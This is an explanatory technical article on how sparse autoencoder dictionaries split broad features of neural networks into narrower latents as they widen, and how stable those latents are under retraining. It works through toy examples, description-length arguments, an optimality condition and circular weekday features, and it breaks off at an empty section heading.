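# Feature splitting in learned representations and the stability of concepts under retraining

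## What does it mean for a learned feature to split?

Feature splitting happens when researchers use a larger set of learned features to describe the inside of a neural network, and several narrower concepts replace one broad one. For example, a small set fitted to a language model may contain one feature that responds to any punctuation mark. In a larger set fitted to the same model, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks may replace it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* as an illustration, not a measured result.

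The network is the same under both descriptions, so did it have one concept of punctuation or many? Would the same three features come back if someone repeated the fitting from a different random start? Both questions also apply to networks that analyze X-rays and MRI scans, where a concept from one hospital is of limited use if it breaks up on images from another scanner or after the developer retrains the model. Most of what researchers know about splitting comes from language models, and the evidence from imaging is newer and much more limited.

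### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input, such as an image patch or a token (a word or piece of a word). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a layer with 512 neurons, so each token's activation there is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space.

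It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept. Mostly this is not so: one neuron in that layer responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which may run across many neurons at once. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction. An activation is then roughly a sum,

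$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j \rho_j\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

where $\rho_j$ is the strength of property $j$ in the input and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is its direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, call this the linear representation hypothesis. It remains a hypothesis, and some concepts seem not to fit it.

A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. Each is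 present independently with probability $p$; the first adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both occur and cancel to zero. This happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in ten thousand at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear decoder does far worse, recovering only half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, which is a good reason to include a nonlinear step in any tool that reads features out.

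### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained network in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them from activations alone. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, computes $m$ coefficients of which nearly all are zero, and rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of $m$ learned directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define the encoder, the decoder and the loss in a form equivalent to this one, apart from an auxiliary term that some versions need:

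$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

Each of the $m$ units is called a latent. A latent's row of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$, its entry in the bias $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ and the function $\sigma$ determine when it fires, and its column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The columns together form the dictionary, and $m$ is the dictionary's width. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty $S$ for using too many latents or using them too strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

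Latents are elements of an SAE's dictionary, and it is disputed whether they correspond to features, which belong to the network. Researchers often call the latents themselves features, as Peter and Søgaard (2025) do in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The natural measure is L0, the number of active latents, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The original design instead penalises L1, the sum of the activation sizes. This works but has two side effects. The penalty reduces every activation, including those that should be large, which harms the reconstruction. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the coefficients and doubling the length of all the decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder direction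 at length one.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty. For each input they keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. This lets a researcher choose L0 directly, but it gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. It keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so the average is $k$ per input, but a single input may use more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, since otherwise a latent's activity on one input would depend on the other inputs in its batch. All these variants favour descriptions that use few latents or small activations, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting from the conditions that the best such description must satisfy.

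Leask and colleagues trained eight SAE dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The narrowest has 768 latents and the widest has 98,304, which is 128 times as many. Yet the average number of latents active on each token, called L0, stays between 35 and 44 across all eight. The wider dictionaries do fit better, with mean squared error falling from 2.72 to 1.14.

The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, so it should not be read as a count of the features in the network. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million ever fired.

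### The first observation of splitting, in 2023

The term "feature splitting" in this sense comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied a one-layer transformer because it was about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained L1 dictionaries on 8 billion of its activations, at widths from 512 to 131,072, and looked closely at what happened as the width rose from 512 to 4,096 and then to 16,384.

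Their best-known example concerns base64, a way of writing arbitrary binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that the strings it fired on decoded to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

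The narrower latents track a real difference in what the network predicts. The latent for digits gives much less weight to another digit coming next, because the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Latents for mathematical prose divide in a similar way. The smallest dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in such text, which favours continuations like "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine-learning text, which favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra, which favours "quotient" and "subgroup".

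Splitting also helped explain a puzzling kind of latent in narrow dictionaries, which fired on every instance of a single token, such as a word-initial P. These latents were puzzling because the network could get the same effect without using this layer. In wider dictionaries, the P latent split into many P latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction. The team interpreted this to mean that the network had never learned a general feature for P, and that the narrow dictionary had been too coarse to separate the context-specific ones.

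The term "splitting" describes only part of what happened to latents from one width to the next. The team linked latents across widths when their activations had a similarity above roughly 0.4, a cut-off they chose partly to keep the resulting graph readable. The graph was not a tree, because some latents divided while others merged with parts of other latents.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited width would return and narrower dictionaries summarize. They acknowledged that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed idea. This caution was wise, because their case for splitting rests on hand-picked examples from one very small network, which are not enough to establish whether every split is sensible. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) later distinguished splits that introduce a new distinction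 from those that only lower L0.

A wider dictionary also contains latents that have not split from anything. Leask and colleagues compared their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents by the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the narrower dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. A new, specific latent is therefore part of a split only if the narrower dictionary has a broad latent for the inputs that it and other specific latents now cover. Sometimes the broad latent remains in the wider dictionary but stops firing on some of those inputs, as when a latent for female words no longer fires on the name "Lily". Researchers call this absorption.

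### What can change between two runs

Every claim about splitting or stability involves comparing at least two training runs, and the meaning of the result depends on how the runs differ. In the table below, a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different set of latents could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the dictionary | Network, data | The number of directions available |
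| Seed of the dictionary | Network, data, width | Chance in fitting the dictionary |
| Size or training time of the network | Source of the data, method of fitting | Finer distinctions inside the network |
| Seed of the network | Network design, data, method of fitting | Chance in training the network |
| Data | Network design, sometimes the trained network itself | Different material to learn from or to describe |

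Experiments rarely change one factor at a time. A wider dictionary also starts from a new set of random directions, so the effects of width and seed are hard to separate. Some of the difference between a narrow dictionary and a wide one would probably also appear between two dictionaries of the same width trained from different seeds. A control that compares two such dictionaries, like the one Leask and colleagues ran, is therefore useful.

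The effect of dictionary width also depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on small networks with 64 hidden neurons and a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew, the measured number of features levelled off with an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, but kept climbing at every width tested with a weight of 0.01. A result about width at one penalty may therefore not hold at another.

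*Med-SegLens* (2026) describes SAEs on a network that outlines regions in brain MRI scans, with expansion factors (dictionary width relative to the size of the activation) of 8, 16 and 32. The small dictionaries gave broad latents, while the largest fragmented them and left many latents that never fired. This matches the pattern in language models, but one imaging study is weak evidence that imaging networks in general behave the same way.

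Comparing networks is even harder. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random seed, then fitted a dictionary to each. The dictionaries also had different seeds and were fitted on activations from different tokens. When a latent in one dictionary had no good match in the other, the team could not tell whether the networks had learned different features or the dictionaries had split the same features differently.

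"Retraining" can refer to the dictionary or to the network. Retraining the dictionary means fitting a new SAE to the activations of an unchanged network. The old and new directions then lie in the same space, so a researcher can compare them by angle. Retraining the network means training it again from a new random start, or continuing from its existing weights with more or different data, as a developer might do when updating a product. After a new random start, the axes of the activation space have no fixed relation to the old ones, so the angle between an old direction and a new one is meaningless. The researcher has to find the concepts again and match them by the inputs on which they fire. Bricken and colleagues did this by correlating activations over about 41 million tokens. With SAEs, retraining the network therefore usually means retraining the dictionary too, and any instability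 in the dictionary also affects the result.

Data can change without any retraining. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model trained at one hospital may be used at a second with scanners from another manufacturer, other imaging settings and a different mix of patients. The network and the dictionary stay the same, but a latent that fired on one kind of lesion at the first hospital may not fire on it at the second, or may fire on something else.

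Researchers can also find a direction for a concept in an imaging model without using an SAE. They choose a concept, such as a fracture, and train a linear classifier to separate the activations of scans that show it from those of other scans. The direction the classifier learns is called a concept activation vector (CAV). With an SAE, people name the directions only after the SAE has learned them.

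## Why does a wider dictionary replace one broad feature with several narrow ones?

Training adjusts an SAE's directions to minimize a loss that measures only reconstruction error and sparsity. Because the loss has no term for keeping a concept in one feature, splitting the concept might lower the loss regardless of how the network uses it. Splitting does so in an example small enough to work out by hand.

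### One parent and four children

Suppose that activations come in four kinds, all equally common. Each contains a parent direction $\mathbf{p}$, which might stand for "punctuation mark", and one of four child directions, which might stand for the comma, full stop, question mark and colon:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}_i, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

All five directions have length one and lie at right angles to one another, so each activation has a squared length of 2. For now the dictionary has no bias.

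With one latent, the best direction is that of the average activation, $\mathbf{p} + \tfrac14(\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{c}_3+\mathbf{c}_4)$. The latent fires equally strongly on all four kinds, so anyone inspecting it would call it a punctuation latent. It leaves a squared error of 0.75 out of 2, because nothing in the dictionary distinguishes a comma from a colon. Its direction is about 27 degrees from $\mathbf{p}$, towards the children, because including their average reduces the error.

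With four latents, the dictionary can contain one direction for each kind of input, $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_i)/\sqrt2$. One active latent with strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ then reconstructs each input exactly. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern, because an encoder row of $\sqrt2\,\mathbf{c}_i$ gives 1.41 on input $i$ and zero on the other three.

Someone who knew how the data arose would probably choose a different dictionary, with separate directions for $\mathbf{p}$ and each of the four children. This "true" dictionary also rebuilds every input exactly, but with two active latents of strength 1.

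| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | Active latents (L0) | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average direction | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Split: $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_i)/\sqrt2$ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| "True": $\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_4$ | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The split dictionary is sparser than the "true" one by both measures, at the same error. The parent no longer has its own direction and remains only as overlap among the four latents. Any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, all of which comes from $\mathbf{p}$.

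If a category and its subcategory have orthogonal directions and each contributes a component of length 1, representing both with a single latent instead of two reduces the L1 norm from 2 to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The reduction is larger for longer chains of categories. With three orthogonal levels, the norm falls from 3 to $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$.

An L1 penalty shrinks activations, but the split dictionary still has a lower loss than the "true" one. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the lowest total loss is $\sqrt2\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ for the split dictionary and $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ for the "true" one, for $\lambda < 2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, these losses are 0.64 and 0.88.

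The same thing happens in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. If only one latent may be active, the "true" dictionary has to leave out either the parent or the child, which gives a squared error of 1, while the split dictionary's error is still zero. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty that compares inputs within a batch, proves a version of this for two latents. At equal reconstruction, both L1 and TopK favour splitting or absorption over orthogonal directions. The paper traces the problem to measuring sparsity one input at a time, which does not reward consistency across inputs.

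*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows something similar with trained SAEs. Its toy model has known features, so an SAE can be built with exactly the right directions. When the limit on active latents was lower than the number of features that usually occur together, trained SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. SAEs with an L0 of 1 or 2 did so even though their latents barely resembled the true features. A researcher comparing them only on reconstruction and sparsity would have picked the wrong dictionary.

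Two latents leave a reconstruction error of 0.5, whether they group the four children two and two or three and one. Three latents leave an error of 0.25 however they group them. The error is therefore the same whether the comma is grouped with the full stop or with the question mark, so small accidents of training could determine the grouping.

The split dictionary in this example is the narrower of the two, but width still matters because representing each combination of features can take many more latents than representing the features separately. If every activation contains one of ten topics and one of ten grammatical roles, 20 latents can describe it with two active at a time, while a separate latent for each combination takes 100. A dictionary with many other features to cover may have no room for 100. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) credits this argument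 to Till, who proposed in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

L0 treats all active latents as equally expensive, however many others they had to be picked from. *Interpretability as Compression* proposes a measure that charges for the picking. It imagines someone sending activations to a friend who already has the decoder. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. If L0 latents are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the length of the message is at most roughly

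$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

This is the description length, and the minimum-description-length principle is to choose the SAE with the shortest message among those that reconstruct equally well.

For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would alone take about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplied by $B$ where its own formula adds it.) The comparison is a little unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because the GPT-2 dictionary loses 7% of the variance and the other two methods lose none. Even so, it shows that the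 sparsest description isn't necessarily the shortest.

The paper also reports a test of the criterion on images of handwritten digits. SAEs of different widths and sparsities were trained to the same reconstruction error, and their description lengths were compared. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents contained small fragments of digits, while wide, very sparse ones contained something close to whole digits from the training set. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be used in several digits. Strokes seem a sensible way to describe a digit, but one small dataset does not establish that the shortest description is usually the most meaningful.

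For splitting, the paper uses a toy model with two yes/no features, A and B, which occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ and occur together with probability $p_{AB}$. An unsplit dictionary has one latent for each and adds both directions when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", of which at most one is active. Both reconstruct perfectly. Their sparsities are

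$$L_0^{\text{unsplit}} = p_A + p_B, \qquad L_0^{\text{split}} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

Splitting lowers L0 if A and B ever occur together, even if they are independent. In that case, "A and B" gets its own latent even though the two coincide only by chance and their combination is not an interesting concept.

Description length gives a different verdict. A yes/no signal that is on with probability $p$ costs $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average. The unsplit dictionary costs $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$, and the split one costs $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$. When the two features are equally common, the split shortens the description only above a certain correlation, which follows from the formulas:

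| How often each feature occurs | Joint frequency if independent | Joint frequency at which splitting breaks even | Correlation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.383 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00027 | 0.017 |

The criterion discourages splitting of common features but hardly affects rare ones. As features become rarer, the joint frequency needed to break even approaches $e \approx 2.7$ times the chance rate, and the corresponding correlation approaches zero. Most latents are rare. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 latents that Dorrell examined, only about 3,700 fired on more than one token in 200. For two features that each occur on one token in 200, a correlation below 0.01 is enough to make the split worthwhile. The formulas in *Interpretability as Compression* therefore suggest that description length, which the paper presents as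 a way to limit undesirable splitting, would limit it only weakly for most of a real dictionary.

The result also depends on how the sender encodes the message. The formulas calculate the description length of each latent separately, as if the latents were independent. The paper's justification is that people can only interpret latents one at a time. If the sender could encode the whole pattern of latents at once, the split and unsplit descriptions would be equally long, because both distinguish the same four cases: neither feature, A only, B only and both.

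Whether a hierarchy shortens the description depends on how the latents are encoded. Suppose the punctuation example also includes blank inputs, so that half of all activations contain no punctuation and the other half are divided evenly among the four marks. If the sender encodes every latent separately, the "true" dictionary takes 3.17 bits per input and the split one takes 2.17. The extra bit encodes the parent latent, which is redundant given the children. But the sender could first state whether there is punctuation and then, only if there is, which mark it is. This takes 2 bits, less than either. The paper makes the same argument with animals and birds, and suggests SAEs arranged as trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is. Description length can therefore favour keeping the parent, but only if the decoder can represent the hierarchy.

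### Why an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict hierarchy

The punctuation example compares only two dictionaries, and a better one that keeps the parent might exist. Dorrell rules this out for a class of cases by deriving a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. Dorrell uses the original loss, with an L1 penalty and directions of length one, but drops the encoder and assumes that each input receives the best possible activations for the dictionary.

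If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", whose directions are at an angle $\theta$, a small change can lower their total activation without changing the reconstruction. The change subtracts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labrador activation from the dog activation on every input, and adds $\varepsilon$ times the dog direction to the labrador direction to compensate. This lengthens the labrador direction by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and restoring it to length one raises the labrador activation by the same proportion. The net reduction is about $\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)$ for each unit of labrador activation, which is positive unless the two directions are identical.

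Only the rule that activations cannot be negative could prevent this reduction in the L1 penalty. It doesn't here, because every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent never fires on an input where the dog latent should be off. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", each firing exactly when it should, is therefore never optimal. If the labrador latent sometimes fired while the dog latent was off, the subtraction would push the dog activation below zero. The dictionary would then need to add a constant to the dog activation on every input, which would increase the L1 penalty, and use the decoder bias to cancel the constant's effect on the reconstruction.

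The same reasoning applies to any two latents $d$ and $j$. Write $z_j$ for the activation of latent $j$, $\bar z_j$ for its average over all inputs, and $\theta_{dj}$ for the angle between the two directions. No small change of this kind lowers the loss if

$$\frac{\min_{z_d = 0} z_j}{\bar z_j} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \frac{\max_{z_d = 0} z_j}{\bar z_j}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over inputs on which latent $d$ is off. The right-hand inequality comes from the change just described, and the left-hand one from the opposite change, which adds activation to latent $d$ instead of subtracting it. For directions at right angles the middle term is 1. In that case latent $j$ must at least sometimes reach its own average while $d$ is off, and at least sometimes be at or below it.

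Dorrell's full condition covers all the latents together:

$$-\cos\boldsymbol{\theta}_d \;\in\; \operatorname{conv}\left\{ \frac{\mathbf{z}^{(i)} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}}{\bar{\mathbf{z}}} \;:\; z_d^{(i)} = 0 \right\}$$

The left side lists the cosines between direction $d$ and every direction in the dictionary, with the signs reversed. The right side has one point for each input on which $d$ is off, and the point's coordinates are the activations of all the latents relative to their averages. The convex hull, written conv, is the smallest region that contains these points and every straight line between them. The list on the left must fall inside this region. Roughly, this means the other latents have to vary widely enough while $d$ is off.

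Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition. When one is absent, the other still takes its full range of values, so the dictionary can keep them separate at any angle. Even strongly correlated features can satisfy it if one occurs clearly without the other on a few inputs. Two features that are never both absent can fail it, because the lowest value of one when the other is absent is then above zero. If their directions are also closely aligned, the left-hand inequality is violated. Dorrell trained dictionaries of two latents on small datasets of each kind, at a range of angles, and found appreciable mixing of the two features only where the condition failed.

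Categories that exclude one another also pass in most circumstances. If category $j$ occurs with probability $q_j$ and some inputs belong to no category, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{j \neq k} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1 \quad \text{for every category } k$$

The four split latents for punctuation are categories of this kind, with cosines of 0.5. If any inputs are blank, the sum is below 0.375 whatever their share, so the split dictionary passes by a wide margin. The "true" dictionary fails because no child occurs without its parent. Splitting makes the dictionary stable by replacing the hierarchy with exclusive categories.

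In the original example without blank inputs, the parent is present in every activation, so if the dictionary has a bias, the bias can represent the parent without reducing sparsity. The best four latents then point along the differences between each child and the average child, and the L1 falls from 1.41 to 0.87, but the parent still has no latent. If the parent sometimes occurs without any of the four children, a general latent can remain through absorption.

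The theory also explains why the broad latent in a narrow dictionary was not quite $\mathbf{p}$. A similar condition applies to features without their own latent. If a dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the optimal dog direction leans towards the labrador direction, even if the network represents the two at right angles. So a broad latent is partly an average of the specific latents that a wider dictionary would separate.

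If the dictionary could grow without limit, splitting would lead to one latent per data point, a result that Dorrell takes from earlier work on matrix factorization. When two latents are active on an input, a new latent pointing straight at that input could replace them with less total activation, as with the diagonal of the square. However, inputs on the same ray from the bias differ only in strength, so one latent covers them all, and inputs within a distance $\lambda/2$ of the bias need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Splitting likewise stops at four in the punctuation example. Activations of language models vary much more continuously, and features that fill a plane or a curve have no natural point at which splitting stops. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic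 Interpretability* (2026) gives conditions under which an additional direction lowers the L1 loss for these features too.

Dorrell tested the condition on a real SAE, the GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 latents, using about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text it was trained on. None of the 14 million ordered pairs among the roughly 3,700 most active latents violated it, and extending the test to 8,800 latents produced no violations either. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the number of pairs suggests, because a pair can pass if the child fires strongly without the parent on a single token. The result does mean that strict hierarchies are absent among the common latents, as the theory predicts.

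The same SAE violated the condition on unfamiliar data. One of its latents responds to French words inside English text. On French Wikipedia, this latent fires so widely that an English grammar latent, for "as" and "like", is active only when the French latent is also active. In the original web text, such grammar latents fire almost entirely on their own. Code, German text and activations from distant layers of the network also produced violations. The new data causes these nested latents, and Dorrell suggests counting them as a check, which takes little compute, on whether a dictionary still fits what it describes.

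### A thousand random latents against two correct ones

In all the cases so far, the features really do occur together, so the split latents could at least describe real combinations. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 construction by Makelov and colleagues that has no such combinations. The data come from two equally likely clouds of points in 100-dimensional space, each normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. The two clouds are the only features in the process that generates the data.

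Makelov and colleagues compared the best possible dictionary of two latents with a dictionary of 1,000 latents that they constructed at random. The random dictionary had the lower combined loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) at every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. The random directions did not depend on any sample of the data, so the result holds for unlimited data and cannot come from memorizing particular points.

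The random latents do better because the loss counts error in all 100 dimensions. Two latents can at most encode which cloud a point belongs to and roughly how far it lies along two directions. The rest of the point's position is noise from the generating process, but failing to reconstruct it still adds to the loss. With a thousand directions, some lie fairly close to almost any deviation, so using them to describe the noise reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty.

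This shows that a wider dictionary can have a lower loss even when there are no finer concepts to find, so a lower loss is not evidence that the narrow latents are real. The narrow latents in a language model may still be real. Base64 text does contain both digits and letters, and the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for them matched differences in the model's predictions. Real activations also do not consist of two round clouds, and comparing 1,000 latents with two does not show at what width between them the larger dictionary starts to have the lower loss.

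Shi and colleagues report one suggestive case from the same work on GPT-2 Small. In a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something, a position attribute with only two values was spread over at least ten latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning, which looks more like the random dictionary than like base64. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different functions in the model.

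### What each argument assumes

The arguments agree that splitting can pay, but they rest on different assumptions, and some of these are unrealistic for a trained SAE.

| Argument | Assumptions about the data | Assumptions about the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and four children | Fixed strengths, exclusive children, a parent that never occurs alone | Exact reconstruction, and no bias in the basic version |
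| Description length | Yes/no features, and enough data to ignore the cost of sending the decoder | A separate code for each latent |
| Convex-hull condition | None in general; the conclusion about hierarchies needs a child that never occurs without its parent | L1 penalty, a local minimum of the loss, the best possible activations for each input |
| 1,000 random latents | Two round clouds in 100 dimensions | A penalty weight of no more than about 7 |

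Fixed strengths matter because a single latent for "A and B" reconstructs the pair exactly only if A and B always occur in the same proportion. If a sentence can be slightly French and very formal, or the reverse, no single direction fits every case, so the dictionary needs either more combination latents or separate latents for French and formal. A strict hierarchy is also a strong requirement, since one clear exception can be enough for a pair to pass Dorrell's test. Real categories often have exceptions, and the theory covers such categories less fully.

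A real SAE may also be unable to compute Dorrell's optimal activations, because a standard encoder takes one weighted sum per latent and sets negative results to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one such latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hull of the concept's activations does not touch the convex hull of the rest. The four kinds of punctuation meet this requirement. Many concepts in real data may not, in which case an optimal split could exist in theory but be impossible for the encoder to compute.

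Training might also fail to find the optimum even when the encoder allows it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 known features. The SAEs typically reached a very low reconstruction error without recovering the features. Fewer than 4% of the features had a closely matching latent, and about ten times too many latents were active. Splitting appeared in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents, and most of those 20 dictionaries had neither the true features nor a tidy division of them. The theory explains why splitting lowers the loss, but only experiments can establish how often a particular SAE splits a particular feature.

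## What if the broad feature was never a single direction?

In the punctuation example, the parent and each child had their own directions, but some features may have no single direction. A language model could place the seven days of the week around a circle in one plane instead of giving each day a separate direction. Monday is then a position in the plane, and the broad feature "day of the week" is the plane. An SAE can only describe the plane with single directions, so it may divide the circle into arcs and use one direction for each. A wider dictionary may divide it into smaller arcs, even where there are no finer concepts to separate.

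### Weekdays and months in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a feature for place names, while dog breeds that each have their own direction are parts that never occur together. The four punctuation marks are reducible because no two of them occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

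The team used SAEs to search for such features. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents pointing in similar directions, so they grouped the latents of trained SAEs by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the reconstructions from three of these groups showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for weekdays and months.

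To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then replaced the circular coordinates of the starting day with those of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane found through the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled days. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so the circle alone does not enable a model to do this arithmetic.

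When the prompt names only the day, the weekdays form seven clusters with nothing between them. But when the prompt said "very early on Monday" or "very late on Monday", the activation in Mistral 7B moved towards Sunday or Tuesday. This matters for splitting because seven fixed points need at most seven latents, while a continuous loop can use many more.

### Slicing a circle

Suppose that points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced latents, of which one may fire with a non-negative activation. The best choice for each point is the nearest latent. If the angle between them is $\delta$, the best activation is $\cos\delta$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. Averaging over a slice, from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, gives

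$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For large $n$ this is about $\pi^2/3n^2$, so doubling the width divides the error by four but never removes it.

If two latents can fire at once, four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because the activations of the two on either side of a point act as its coordinates. Adding more latents cannot reduce the error, but it reduces the average L1 because each point then lies closer to a latent.

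| Evenly spaced latents | Mean squared error, one active | Mean squared error, two active | Mean L1, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0 | 1.01 |

A TopK SAE with two active latents therefore can't lower its loss by using more than four latents on this circle. Thinner slices do keep lowering an L1 penalty, though by less each time.

Rotating all the latents by the same angle changes which latent is nearest to a given point but leaves the average error and the average L1 unchanged, so the slices have no preferred position. If eight latents turn by 22.5 degrees, each ends up midway between two of the old positions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to both. If four latents turn by 45 degrees, the similarity is only 0.71. Two training runs could therefore find the same plane but different latents within it.

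Real data can remove this freedom. If the points sit in seven tight clusters, a dictionary with seven latents has the lowest error with one latent on each cluster, and any rotation increases the error. Each slice then corresponds to a real weekday, and two runs should agree on the slices.

### When splitting is unavoidable

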